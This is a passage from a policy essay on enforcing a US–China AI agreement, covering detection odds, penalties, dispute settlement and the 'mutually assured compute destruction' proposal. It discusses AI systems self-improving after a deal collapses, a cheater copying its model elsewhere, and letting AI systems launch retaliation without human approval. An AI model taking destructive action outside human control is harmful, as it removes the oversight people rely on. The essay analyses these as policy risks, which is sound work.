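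If governments signed an AI agreement because they feared powerful AI, resuming the race would be a dangerous way to punish a cheat. The fear that discourages a state from cheating may also discourage it from retaliating, and its rival may count on that. If the rival expects to be punished only half the time when caught, a penalty of 5 becomes an expected penalty of 2.5, and the chance of detection needed to deter cheating that would gain it 10 rises from 67% to 80%.

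Iklé also doubted that international opinion would hold a violator to account for long, because people forget. The injured state might decide that other policies mattered more. Even a clear case can take years to settle. The National Institute for Public Policy's *Securing Compliance With Arms Control Agreements* includes a large Soviet radar near Krasnoyarsk among its four cases. American intelligence identified the radar in 1983, and its location violated a 1972 treaty on missile defences, but the Soviet government did not admit the violation until 1989. A site with 1,000 H100s could complete about 75 training runs of 10²⁴ FLOP in six years.

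Much of the evidence in an AI dispute would be less clear than a radar the size of a large building. Under the Reagan administration, the United States accused the Soviet Union and its allies of using toxic weapons, known as "Yellow Rain", in Afghanistan and Southeast Asia. Roberts writes that the American failure to persuade allies damaged the country's credibility in later disputes, but adds that the allies may have found it more convenient to argue about evidence than to join in punishing anyone. Governments that would bear the burden of a response may therefore interpret doubt too generously, contrary to the fifth step's assumption that they interpret it in the worst way.

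Someone also has to decide whether a violation took place. A joint commission of the two rivals can discuss evidence in private, as American and Soviet officials did from the 1970s, but it deadlocks if they disagree. The United States and China can both veto UN Security Council resolutions. The physicist Zia Mian suggested that the International Court of Justice judge disputes instead, but the Carnegie Endowment (2010) questioned how fast and effective this would be. Court cases usually take years. Daley proposes that the parties define a serious breach and its consequences beforehand, then combine continuous monitoring with a rapid process for challenges.

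Plan A, the AI Futures Project's scenario, leaves largely open how the two sides would settle disputes. In one episode, Chinese and American regulators disagree about whether a new training method is safe, and their presidents shout and bargain until they agree to ban it. *AI 2040*, a critical review of the scenario, objects that states sign agreements partly to avoid settling disputes by threats. The project replies in the same discussion that its loose arrangement would still be better than none, and that it would welcome a better one. The reviewer doubts that a better one exists, because a procedure acceptable to one side would tend to be unacceptable to the other.

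### Why the leader and the laggard want different deals

A state that is behind gains from an agreement that stops its rival from pulling further ahead. The leader gives up part of its advantage and probably has more technical secrets for inspectors to find. Daley says that even advance warning of large training runs would be unattractive to a leader that expected to make its lead last.

McGuire, a former Biden administration official, wants agreements that would place some constraints on China's AI development and "modest constraints" on American capabilities, according to Brookings' *How the US and China can cooperate to reduce urgent AI risks*. Washington has clear reasons to prefer such terms, but Beijing does not. In Townhall's *Trump Has the Cards for an AI Deal With China* (2026), the columnist recalls telling a counterpart in Beijing how the superpowers had gradually come to cooperate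 on nuclear weapons. The counterpart replied that this "did not end well for the Soviet Union."

Plan A assumes that China would accept a deal because it was losing and would prefer an enforced tie. The critical review in *AI 2040* puts the American lead in models at perhaps eight months and says it is unclear whether Chinese leaders would see this as a threat to their survival, given how many other industries China leads. The AI Futures Project accepts that its argument would be weaker if China caught up, but replies that the United States would then have more reason to want an agreement.

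The best time to negotiate may be when neither side is confident of winning. Washington and Moscow, for example, agreed to strong inspections when their nuclear forces were roughly equal. Noahpinion's *23 low-regret recommendations for AI policy* proposes both developing verification for states that distrust each other and extending the American lead to gain leverage. These goals could conflict, because a longer lead might make China keener to negotiate but could make the United States less willing to accept the result.

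### Raising the cost of cheating

States can respond to distrust by relying more on punishment. If undetected cheating would gain a state 100 and the chance of detection is 70%, cheating leaves the state worse off on average when the penalty for getting caught is more than 43.

*How to Make an AI Deal With China* (Salib and Goldstein, 2026) argues that China won't accept an agreement that leaves it permanently second, so the United States should be ready to threaten "throttling" to encourage a deal that slows both countries. Trade in chips is the obvious place to apply this pressure. It might bring China into negotiations, and the threat of renewed restrictions could then discourage cheating. But the United States may have less leverage than it seems, because Washington has already restricted many of the chips it could threaten to withhold, and in November Beijing was itself holding up about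 600,000 H200s in Hong Kong. Economic pressure also doesn't improve detection, and a state would have more reason to suspect its rival of cheating if the rival had signed under threat.

The AI Futures Project proposes a harsher penalty, which it calls mutually assured compute destruction. Forethought's *Plan A's problem with dry tinder* explains that, under this proposal, the United States would put nearly all its data centres in Mongolia, within China's reach, and China would put its own in Canada. The chips would also need regular encrypted messages from the rival to keep running. If one side broke the agreement, the other could withhold the messages and destroy the violator's data centres. *AI 2027's author returns with a plan to change the ending*, a summary of an interview about the plan, says that the arrangement would apply to computers built after the deal. Each country would keep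 its older chips in storage at home.

This would make the consequences of getting caught much worse, provided that the other side acted quickly. Plan A lets the world's compute grow about 100-fold by 2033 and another 100-fold by 2040, while restricting improvements to algorithms. If the agreement collapsed, AI systems could use those chips to improve themselves. The project estimates that every tenfold increase in compute would make this process about five times faster. Forethought calculates that a year's worth of progress might take two weeks if the collapse came in 2033, and less than a day if it came in 2040. A response that took several days could come too late, and the cheater might already have copied its model elsewhere.

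Forethought worries most about whether the injured state would carry out its threat to punish the cheat. Fear of retaliation, which discourages attacks in nuclear deterrence, would here discourage the punishment, because the cheat would then attack the injured state's own data centres. China would have a further reason to hesitate. In the scenario, it has about half as much compute as the United States by 2040, but it would have a tenth as much if both sides lost everything except their stored chips.

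Forethought suggests that states could make the threat credible by eventually letting highly reliable AI systems carry it out without human approval. False alarms make this very dangerous. With the earlier figures, 78% of alarms about a rival with a 2% chance of cheating would be wrong. For 99% of alarms to be right at the same detection rate, monitors could raise only about one false alarm in every 7,000 years of honest behaviour.

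The review in *AI 2040* notes that radar can show when nuclear missiles are in the air, whereas the equivalent signal for AI might be the opinion of experts who often disagree. The reviewer adds that a country whose economy depended less on AI chips might start the destruction for its own advantage. Friedman argues in *AI 2040 Mistakes Technical Legibility for Political Feasibility* that deliberately vulnerable data centres could invite a first strike, and that the plan treats Canada and Mongolia as convenient locations while overlooking their own interests. *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* (Arnold, 2025) raises a related difficulty with the sabotage threats in *Superintelligence Strategy*, which also depend on seeing what a rival is doing. Harsher penalties can deter cheating at a lower detection rate, but they make each mistaken accusation much more damaging.

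### Reducing the gain from cheating

A notice-only agreement, such as the one Daley examines, would let a state do any run openly if it declared it, so hiding a run would gain the state only surprise. If that gain were worth 10 instead of 100, and the loss from being caught were 5, the probability of detection needed to deter cheating would fall from 95% to 67%. The penalties could also be mild, such as extra inspections or a suspension of market access, so a false alarm would do less damage.

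Such an agreement would give the two governments practice in investigating alarms before the stakes rose. It would also create a record of declarations that each could compare with its own intelligence. A few years of accurate declarations would be some evidence of good faith, though weaker than it looks, because a state has little reason to lie when the rules permit almost everything.

A disadvantage of advance notice is that it doesn't slow AI development. Someone who thinks the next large training run could produce an uncontrollable model would learn when it was due to start but have no right to stop it. One state could also still gain a decisive lead, and a state that expected to do so might value surprise very highly. Daley considers reciprocal warning plausible only if both sides expect to keep competing and neither expects a small lead to last.

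Governments seem closer to this kind of arrangement than to a cap. Before the September summit, Campbell (2026), in *The Narrow Path to a Trump-Xi AI Deal*, judged a sweeping agreement to slow AI unlikely but saw an opening for narrower cooperation. Fortune's *China and the U.S. agree to set up a new AI safety* (2026) reported the safety channel that followed, which covers incidents but doesn't require notice of training runs. The industry analyst Paul Triolo would build on the dialogue by adding agreed red lines and a mechanism for managing crises. Either government could also use the channel to give advance notice of its largest runs without admitting inspectors, but its rival would have to rely on its own intelligence to detect any runs left out.
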